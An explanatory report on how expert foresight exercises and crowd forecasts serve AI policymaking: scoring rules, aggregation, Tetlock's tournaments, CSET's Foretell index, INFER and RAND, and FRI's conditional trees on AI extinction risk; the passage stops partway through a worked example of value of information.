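# Expert foresight on AI for policymakers: how the exercises work, how their questions are chosen, and how they compare with crowd forecasts

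## What an expert foresight exercise is and how forecasts are judged

A curated expert foresight exercise collects experts' judgements about the future in a structured way. The organisers choose both the experts and the questions. The American research organisation RAND ran early exercises in the 1950s on how technology would affect warfare. More recent ones have covered epidemics, wars and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). The questions about AI include how fast it will improve, how it will affect the economy and security, and which policies would help.

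Much of an exercise's value depends on the choice of experts and questions. Engineers who build AI systems may know a lot about next year's models but very little about labour markets. Forecasts of scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do) cannot help an employment minister much, even if they prove accurate.

Policymakers who distrust hand-picked panels can use crowd forecasts, prediction markets or trend extrapolation instead. A crowd forecast combines the answers of a large group that anyone, or nearly anyone, may join; the website Metaculus hosts many of them. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price can be read as a probability, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by correcting it. This requires a large, liquid and legal market, which was hard to find when IFP published *Can Policymakers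 Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a think-tank review of the evidence. In trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a line or a model to past data and extends it. This takes little work and is hard to beat while the trend holds, but accuracy can fall sharply when the trend stops. Thomas Scherer gives an example in fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*: a model from a CIA task force, which ranked countries by their risk of instability, caught 86% of the cases between 1995 and 2004 but 35% in the following decade.

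### The main formats

The simplest format is the one-off survey, in which the organisers ask everyone the same questions once. In April 2020, for instance, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). A survey like this gives policymakers estimates and ranges, which may go out of date within weeks. A repeated panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions its members at intervals, so it also shows which way opinion is moving and how fast.

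In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to predict the answers to many questions, usually updating their forecasts as news comes in. The organisers score the forecasts against what happened. The tournament produces a set of probabilities and a record of how accurate each participant has been so far.

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Each expert first answers alone. The coordinators then share the group's average answer, often with unsigned reasons, and everyone may revise. The rounds continue until the answers settle, which produces a group judgement and the reasons behind it. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior participant from deciding the result. RAND invented the method for its work on warfare, and researchers have since applied it to other subjects, including EU regulation of AI. Scherer's review for fp21 concludes that Delphi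 improves accuracy about as much as other group methods that take less time.

Scenario exercises produce descriptions of possible futures, with or without probabilities attached. A common method combines two possible outcomes for each of two major uncertainties to make four futures, then asks participants what they would do in each. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) describes the purpose as thinking creatively about a range of futures, without assessing how likely they are. This purpose makes success hard to show. Scherer found little evidence that such methods work, mostly because their practitioners have rarely tested them. Twenty years after a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health sector, participants told researchers that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them.

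Finally, a government may keep a standing advisory group of experts who meet regularly and take questions as they arise. The group mostly gives reasons and recommendations, and seldom numbers, but unlike with a survey, a minister can ask follow-up questions.

The other products matter as much as the probability. The forecaster Michael Story, quoted by IFP, recalls that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, most valued explanations of how the virus would spread and what might stop it. A percentage alone gives an official no reasoning to work with, but an explanation without a percentage is hard to check afterwards.

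### Making a forecast that can fail

Vague language protects forecasters and misleads the people they advise. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells the case of the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff put the invasion's chances at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took the phrase to mean something better.

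To be judged, a forecast needs a number and a question with resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for how and when someone will judge it. "What will happen in the war in Ukraine?" has no such rules. "Will the war kill more than 100,000 people in 2024?" could have them, once the organisers had named a source for the count. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes three tests for questions in a tournament on disease outbreaks: the wording had to allow only one reading, the possible answers had to cover every case without overlapping, and an authoritative source, chosen beforehand, had to publish the result on time. These tests are sensible, but they favour questions about things somebody already counts, and much of what worries governments about AI has no official statistic.

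For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability. For a number, she usually gives a quantile forecast, which lists the values that the outcome has, for example, a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. If her 25% value for next year's deaths is 20,000, she thinks there is a one in four chance of fewer than 20,000 deaths. Some exercises require much more detail. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*) submitted their crowd's predictions to the European hub for COVID-19 forecasts, which required 23 such values for every quantity.

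One test of a set of forecasts is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. For example, about a fifth of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance occur. Recchia and colleagues could check calibration because they had also asked for a range with a 75% chance of containing the true answer. About three quarters of the experts' ranges should have contained it, but only 36% to 57% did, depending on which of the four questions was asked. The experts were therefore far too confident. On the question about deaths, their median estimate was 30,000, and the actual number was 75,346. Members of the public who did well on a numeracy test were less calibrated than the experts, with only 10% to 27% of their ranges containing the answer.

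### The Brier score

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be worthless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ada gives an event a 70% chance and Ben gives it 20%.

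| | The event happens (o = 1) | It does not happen (o = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Ben, 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so Ada and Ben each do better than that under one outcome and worse under the other. A single result proves little, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Over many questions, the scores begin to show who forecasts better. If 70 out of 100 such events occur, Ada averages 0.21 and Ben 0.46.

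If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true chance is q, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no skill can remove. It is small for near-certain events, so forecasters who pick those events will tend to score well, and comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions. Some studies add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so figures from different studies may not be on the same scale.

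### Why the middle of a group does well

An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares AI systems with people, scores 39 skilled forecasters as a group, using their median forecast on each question, and does the same for 500 members of the public. For quantile forecasts, organisers can take the median of everyone's 25% values, then the median of their 50% values, and so on.

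On any one yes-or-no question, the median forecast cannot beat most of the group, because everyone on the side of it nearer the actual outcome scores at least as well. Its advantage appears over several questions. Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which occur. On each event one person says 90%, one says 70% and one says 30%, and each person gives each forecast once. The person who says 90% beats the median, but that is a different person each time. Each person's average Brier score is about 0.20, while the median, which is always 70%, has a better average of 0.09.

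Real crowds behave rather like this. In Sell and colleagues' 562-person disease forecasting tournament, the typical forecaster did no better than chance, scoring about 0.465 on the study's many-answer scale, where lower is better. A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it. No individual beat the organisers' full method, which scored 0.245. It discarded old forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records and frequent updates.

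That method also pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. If several people have each reached 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%. Mellers and colleagues describe a version that averages the group's odds and raises the result to a power estimated from past questions. With a power of 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so 70% becomes about 84%.

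Taking the median forecast doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction. Most of the experts who forecast Covid-19 deaths in April 2020 guessed too few, so their median was too low as well. Specialists who share training, an employer or a stake in the subject are more likely to err together than a mixed crowd is.

### How expertise came under suspicion

The case against experts as forecasters comes mainly from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review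 of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts. They report that experts barely outperformed well-informed non-experts, if at all, and that neither group did well against simple rules. Often they would have scored better by calling all three outcomes equally likely. Those who drew on many ideas (Tetlock's "foxes") usually beat those who explained everything with one big theory ("hedgehogs"), but the foxes also did worse than the simple rules.

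Tetlock draws more careful conclusions from the book than the many people who cite it as proof that experts know nothing about the future. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study gave the experts little reason to try hard, because it promised them anonymity and had no public winners or losers.

The next test provided the incentives. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, in which five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The intelligence community chose the questions, which ranged from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best methods beat the simple average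 of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Better recruits, training and teamwork each contributed roughly 10%, and better statistics for combining the forecasts added 35%.

The public's attention, though, went to the forecasters. Each year the project took its most accurate 2%, named them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. A superforecaster is therefore a generalist whom organisers choose for very high accuracy in past tournaments, not for subject knowledge. If their accuracy had been due to luck, the group should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this did not happen in either of two consecutive years. Mellers and colleagues found that the best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated their forecasts.

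### How large is the generalists' edge?

The evidence does not support the story, which soon spread, that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified material by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, traced the figure to a study that compared the Good Judgment Project's best statistical method with a prediction market among analysts. The project's entry pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and benefited from a more sophisticated way of combining them. When both sides used a market, they did about equally well, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. IFP put the project's edge in a like-for-like comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. Good Judgment, the company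 that grew out of the project, acknowledges that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

technicalities and colleagues found only one study that pitted a crowd of experienced forecasters against a crowd of experts. It was an unpublished extension of the disease tournament, and the forecasters won by about 3%. People who were both did best of all. Overall, IFP credit top forecasters with a small average advantage, perhaps 10% or more over experts who have no training in probability. The same consultants wrote both reviews, so they amount to one careful opinion and not two.

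Crowds have sometimes forecast better than experts and sometimes worse. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts on American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But American intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from December 2021, while Metaculus users kept the probability below 50% until mid-February 2022. The same experts can also differ in skill across related questions. In the surveys behind *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the median expert at first did worse than an unskilled baseline when forecasting the next week's cases, but better than the baseline when forecasting deaths by the end of the year.

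It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The ACE questions concerned geopolitics, where a diligent newspaper reader can learn how often governments fall or ceasefires hold. They also had to resolve during the tournament, whereas many AI questions that matter to governments look years ahead. With only 40% confidence, technicalities and colleagues suspect that expertise helps more in machine learning, because forecasters have to understand how performance grows with computing power before they can predict it. But experts may also have professional loyalties and financial interests that outsiders lack. Past scores cannot yet settle whether expertise helps on the largest questions, because forecasts of human-level AI have almost no resolved cases to learn from, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

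### What a policymaker needs to know

A government deciding what to do about AI needs to know when something will happen, how large its effects will be, and what a given action would change. Timing is the easiest of these to turn into a question with resolution criteria, and forecasters have given it the most attention. The size of the effects is harder to turn into such a question. If forecasters knew that a system could do an accountant's work by 2028, they would still know little about how many accountants would lose their jobs, because that also depends on prices, law and the habits of firms.

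The effect of an action is the hardest thing to forecast, and the decision depends on it. Sarma and colleagues write that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate one event on the assumption that another event or policy has occurred. Comparing a forecast that assumes a policy with one that assumes its absence has two problems as a way to estimate the policy's effect. First, only one of the two conditions will occur, so the other forecast can't be scored. Second, forecasters may expect more AI accidents in the world with a strict safety law simply because accidents lead parliaments to pass such laws. A minister who took the difference between the forecasts to be the law's effect would wrongly conclude that safety rules cause accidents.

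## Foretell: breaking a policy question into parts that can be forecast

A question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to matter much to a minister. Forecasters can estimate how many visas the United States will issue to Chinese scientists next year, and anyone can check the answer later. But no agency publishes a figure that shows whether the United States and China are heading for a cold war. Tetlock, Mellers and J. Peter Scoblic conceded that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts from that sentence.

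The three worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which launched a crowd forecasting platform called Foretell in 2020. It soon had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. The design simplified Tetlock's idea of asking clusters of short-term questions, each easy to score, whose answers together make one side of a large debate look more plausible. CSET's staff chose the scenarios and questions, and the crowd made the forecasts.

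### From a scenario to a number

The method has five steps. Analysts begin with scenarios for a date three to seven years away and break each one down into predictors, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it. CSET's scenarios for 2025 combined rising or falling tension between the United States and China with a boom or decline in the American AI industry. Aiken and Page (2020) introduced these scenarios that June in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*.

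In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tension rises while the industry booms. Commercial and security goals repeatedly conflict, and the Pentagon and the AI companies become deeply divided. In "Virtually Integrated", tension eases and the industry booms, helped by remote workforces around the world. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension rises while the economy deteriorates and becomes less globalised, and AI companies rely more on defence money. CSET left out the fourth combination, less tension and a declining industry, because it judged it unlikely after consulting experts. Each scenario calls for different policies on matters such as export controls and immigration. A government can prepare for all of them, but that takes more resources, so it helps to know which is becoming more likely.

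Most predictors are as hard to observe as the scenarios, so the second step is to find metrics for them. CSET chose four metrics for rising US-China tension: trade between the two countries, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The third step is to collect each metric's past values, show them to the crowd and ask for forecasts.

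In the fourth step, analysts compare the crowd's forecast with a projection from exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that uses only past values. The gap between the two is the trend departure. Page and colleagues call it a surprise factor, a signal that analysts should reconsider their assumptions.

Trade in goods shows how this works. The crowd expected a total of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion less than the historical projection of about $647 billion. Whether that is a large gap depends on how much trade usually moves around, so CSET divided it by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the past pattern would lead one to expect. That interval was $156 billion wide:

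Trend departure = 142 / 156 = 0.9

The projection lies in the middle of its interval, so any departure above 0.5 falls outside the expected range. The division also puts dollars, visas and survey answers on the same scale, so analysts can aggregate them in the final step. CSET gave each departure a positive sign if it pointed towards more tension, then averaged them.

| Metric | Trend departure | Equal weights | More weight on trade |
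|---|---|---|---|
| Falling US-China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Falling share of O visas for Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| More unfavourable American views of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Rising US-China tension** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

With equal weights, the sum is 2.5 and the average is 0.625, which rounds to 0.6. An analyst who thinks trade matters most and the incursions least might prefer the weights in the last column, which give 0.45 + 0.22 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.77, or 0.8. The forecasts are the same in both columns, so nearly a fifth of the higher score comes from the analyst's opinion about what tension consists of. No later event can show which weights were right.

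Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. The crowd expected both tension and the Pentagon's spending on AI research to exceed their trends, with a trend departure of 0.2 for spending. But the largest trend departure in the results, 5.2, was for remote jobs in software engineering, and a growing remote economy was a predictor of a different scenario, Virtually Integrated. If Page and colleagues had averaged all the predictors for each scenario, counting evidence against it as negative, that one metric would have put Virtually Integrated comfortably first. They chose not to calculate scenario scores, reasoning that a second round of averaging would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics. That was sensible, but it means that their ranking of the scenarios came from judgement and not from the index.

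### What the index misses

A trend departure measures how far the crowd's forecast differs from the past trend. A value of 0.6 is therefore neither a 60% chance that tension will rise nor a measure of how tense relations are. If relations had worsened at a steady rate for ten years and the crowd expected that to continue, the departure would be zero. A warning system based on trend departures can therefore detect a change in the trend but misses a steady decline.

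The measure also becomes less sensitive after a shock. Trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. That shortfall made the series look more volatile, which widened the interval for 2021 to $156 billion. The crowd's forecast for 2021 had a departure of 0.9, but it would have been 2.0 with the older interval.

The hardest problem is whether the metrics track what they stand for. Trade can fall because governments are quarrelling or because a pandemic has closed factories and ports. In the archived question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020), the crowd's forecast when the question closed in March 2021 put 46% on a 2021 total between $480 billion and $560 billion, and only 9% on more than $640 billion. The total was more than $640 billion, so the simple projection had picked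 the right range. If the crowd had agreed with the projection, the trade metric would have added nothing to the tension index, which would have been 0.4. Yet American policy treated China as a strategic competitor throughout that year, so booming trade was a poor sign of good relations.

Foretell's crowd did better on other metrics. In March 2021 CSET checked the first 16 metrics to resolve, using the same scale. The crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was clearly closer on nine metrics and the projection on two, and CSET called the other five ties. For trade in 2020, one of the nine, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. Two large surprises, in remote work and visas, account for part of the crowd's lead, but without them the crowd's average error would still have been lower,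 at about 0.25 against the projection's 0.4.

These results show that people who read the news in 2020 could improve on a projection of earlier trends, which is a modest test in a year when a pandemic upset so many of them. CSET warned that the sample was small and that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Where that risk seemed high, CSET repeated the comparison using earlier forecasts and found no material difference. The crowd wrongly expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both declined.

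By 2025 the world looked most like the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario. The American AI industry was booming. American imports from China fell by 29.7% in a year and exports to China by 25.8%, leaving goods trade between the two countries at $414.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). The two governments fought over tariffs and export controls. Washington's decision to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and to collect 25% of the proceeds, set off the kind of dispute between commercial and security interests that the scenario describes. The Domestic & Securitized scenario fits less well because total American imports grew by 4.6% as buyers turned to Mexico, Taiwan and others.

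Even so, the scenario fits events imperfectly. The American national security strategy of November 2025 did not name China as a competitor, and in April 2026 the US trade representative said that the president wanted stability. The outcome also does not prove the index right, because Page and colleagues had picked two of the three scenarios, and a random choice of two would have included the right one two times in three. An official who relied on trade as a guide would also have seen tension apparently easing in 2021, four years before the fall in trade that the scenario implied.

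### The crowd as arbiter

An official may not know what to do with even an accurate forecast. If she learns that conflict in the South China Sea has a 7% chance of occurring in the next six months, she may not know whether her colleagues had assumed a higher or lower chance, or what it would mean if they had. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, tried to supply that context. The people in a policy debate would effectively choose the questions and forecast the answers, and the crowd would then forecast them too.

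The debate was about the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, which had become contentious after Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's military work. Page recruited 17 stakeholders from defence, industry and academia, partly with the help of an AI research assistant. They included people from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and CSET's own staff. To mimic a real policy discussion, he wanted informed people who disagreed rather than a representative sample of the field.

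In the interviews, Page asked the stakeholders to imagine that in five years the relationship was better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. Their answers produced six factors, such as Chinese military aggression and protests by technology workers, and two measures of the relationship itself: contracts and the Pentagon's access to talent. Page then chose 19 metrics to represent them. In a survey, ten stakeholders expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change, and two expected it to get worse.

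By 4 November 2021, 382 members of the Foretell crowd had made more than 2,700 forecasts on the same metrics. The two groups of stakeholders differed significantly on three of the 19 metrics.

| Metric | Camp expecting improvement | Camp expecting no change or worse | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
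| Annual value of those companies' Pentagon contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The crowd sided with the less optimistic camp all three times. Page compares it to a reliable third party who can settle a dispute between the two sides. An optimist who is counting on fast growth in contracts has reason to reconsider if a large group with no stake in the argument expects slower growth. The process can also show people where they are outliers. The average stakeholder gave a 24% chance that China would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months, and the crowd gave 15%, but some stakeholders thought it more likely than not.

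These results warrant caution. With 17 people and 19 metrics, chance alone would produce about one significant difference at the usual 5% threshold, and a gap between 28% and 31% is small. The stakeholders also answered only once, while the crowd could keep updating. The crowd forecast $239 billion in annual investment in private American technology companies, compared with the stakeholders' $183 billion, and Page attributes much of the gap to figures published after the stakeholders answered. Foretell also had not yet shown that its crowd was more accurate than specialists like these, because its check of 16 metrics had compared the crowd only with trend lines.

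A deeper limit is that experts may disagree about causes. Page distinguishes forecast disagreements, which are about what will happen, from factor disagreements, which are about what effect it would have. The stakeholders broadly agreed on most factors. For example, 82% thought more Chinese military aggression would bring the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer, and nobody thought it would drive them apart. But they disagreed about the strength of the American technology sector, with 24% saying growth would improve the relationship and 29% saying it would damage it. Everyone who expected growth to help was in the optimistic camp, although the difference between the camps was not statistically significant.

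The crowd can't settle that argument by forecasting revenue. Even if both camps accept its figure of $2.3 trillion, people who believe that rich companies have more to offer the Pentagon will be disappointed, while people who believe that rich companies can afford to turn it down will be relieved. Some causes that stakeholders mentioned, such as the Pentagon's culture, AI regulation and the obstacles facing companies new to defence work, had no usable metric, and Page acknowledges that the method could not capture them.

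He suggests adding conditional forecasts of what would happen with and without a given policy. These would at least make the experts put numbers on their causal beliefs, although the problems with reading such forecasts as a policy's effect would remain. The study also did not calculate any metric's value of information, which is how much learning the metric's outcome would improve a forecast of the relationship as a whole. Without this, it could show where the camps differed most but not which difference was most worth resolving.

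### From a university pilot to RAND

In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, which had built the platform. Open Philanthropy supported the programme with a grant.

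INFER involved officials in choosing questions. According to its *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), INFER staff worked with parts of the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence community to break strategic questions looking ten or more years ahead into events that forecasters could track. Subjects that year included American competitiveness in AI and microelectronics. Officials received quarterly reports, and alerts when the crowd's forecasts changed. INFER reported that officials valued the forecasters' reasons at least as much as the forecasts. ARLIS, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, adds that asking everyone for numbers may reveal that operational staff and their senior colleagues expect different futures, a benefit similar to what Page had sought.

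Outsiders found it harder to see results. The *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022* questioned how INFER's parent organisation was spending the $8 million it had received from Open Philanthropy, but acknowledged that reports and infrastructure might cost that much.

RAND took over the programme in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. Its review of the year, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions. The team supplied forecasts to RAND researchers studying Russian disinformation in Germany and to an unnamed government body interested in security hotspots. It also hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with RAND's analysts. Both this review and INFER's describe forecasts reaching people who advise the government, but neither names a decision that a forecast changed.

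RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared a Delphi panel of experts with crowd forecasts on whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that digests think-tank reports, the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate. The questions concerned 2026 and 2030, so only the 2026 forecasts can have been scored, and a result on one narrow technical subject is weak evidence about crowds in general.

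The programme had closed by August 2026, and its closing notice does not include a reason. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 were scored.

### Why officials rarely used crowd forecasts

The best evidence on how officials treat such platforms comes from a prediction market that the American intelligence community opened on its classified network in 2010. Staff traded in points instead of money, and 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. But one person interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. None of the interviewees knew of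 any attempt to put forecasts from the ACE tournament's polls into finished reports.

The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took responsibility for the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their job of researching new methods, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programmes. They asked how new forecasting initiatives could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, and ignorance of the platforms' accuracy in 48%. Difficulty of use and lack of transparency each came up in only 8%. The researchers recruited interviewees mainly through earlier forecasting projects and their own contacts,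 so the figures describe the views of people already familiar with the tools, not of intelligence staff in general.

The bureaucratic obstacles had little to do with the quality of the forecasts. No office was responsible for putting the forecasts into reports. A market that gives a junior analyst the same weight as her boss threatens the boss's standing, and a record of probabilities lets others count everyone's mistakes. One interviewee had assumed the market's users were bored people without "an actual job". Many thought a powerful champion would solve the problem, since analysts would start citing crowd forecasts if a senior official asked to see them. Sixty percent said the intelligence community should require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, while others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

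The lack of interest is closer to the problem Foretell set out to solve. One interviewee said that few high-stakes choices depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" because their designers preferred things they could measure. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the same criticism of the IARPA tournaments, whose organisers wanted many questions that were easy to write and resolve. It recommends involving the officials who will use the forecasts in writing the questions, and giving them a simple way to request new ones.

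Researchers have kept trying to connect broad policy questions to narrower ones that can be forecast. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint paper by RAND and Metaculus, again combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to the methods analysts already use, which they may find less threatening than a rival method.

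At a Harvard Kennedy School (2026) conference that June, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that researchers often begin with the academic literature, which may be a poor guide to what is useful. He advised them to "start with questions that policymakers actually care about" and then ask how forecasting could help. INFER had been doing much of this since 2022, so consulting officials about questions is evidently not enough to keep a programme running. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told the same panel that she judges success in a disaster by whether 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. To help an official who thinks this way, forecasters would have to estimate how much harm each available action would prevent. Foretell's index did not include such estimates.

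## Conditional trees: asking experts which questions would tell us most

Foretell's analysts used their judgement to break a large question into smaller ones, without measuring how much each answer would tell them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that includes Philip Tetlock, tried to measure this. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes its project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. FRI asked experts which events in the coming decades would most change their minds about one distant question, turned the answers into forecasting questions, and scored each question by how informative its answer would be.

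The distant question, which FRI calls the ultimate question, was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. FRI defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. A government that takes this risk seriously can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so it needs earlier signs. FRI was looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would greatly change someone's view of the larger one.

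### From an interview to a question

FRI interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or AI governance. FRI found them through its funder's recommendations and its own contacts. It had hoped for a mix of opinions, but 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. To balance them, FRI also interviewed three superforecasters who thought the risk was below 10%.

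Each interview took about an hour. The expert gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The expert chose the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and each branch leads to a new probability of the final outcome. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

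Most of the experts' ideas were too vague to forecast. One expert imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, for example through a blacklist, followed by an inadequate response. FRI's question writers turned this into measurable events. The question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cause one of several similar harms. The writers also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions so that no event would be nearly impossible or nearly certain. Some of the expert's meaning was lost, since the summary of the finished question does not mention the inadequate response.

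The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. So eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, while five FRI colleagues and collaborators guessed which ones would seem informative to worried experts. FRI used the results to choose a shortlist, and the same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, so every question had four to six expert answers.

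### What an answer is worth

A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way, and its answer would change the forecast of the ultimate question. FRI's measure, the value of information, combines the two. Let p be the forecaster's current probability of the ultimate event and q the probability that the crux comes true. Let p₁ be the probability of the ultimate event if the crux comes true, and p₀ the probability if it does not. Then:

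Value of information = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

D(a, p) = a × log(a/p) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

The result is how much the forecaster can expect their logarithmic score to improve if they learn the answer to the crux. The logarithmic score is an alternative to the Brier score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. FRI divides this improvement by the one they could expect from learning the answer to the ultimate question. A score of 5% means that learning the answer to the crux would, on average, remove a twentieth of the forecaster's uncertainty about the ultimate question.

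The Brier score makes the idea easier to follow. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10%, and a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The forecast would rise to 30% if the crux came true and fall to 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. As before, the expected Brier score for a correct probability p is p(1 − p).

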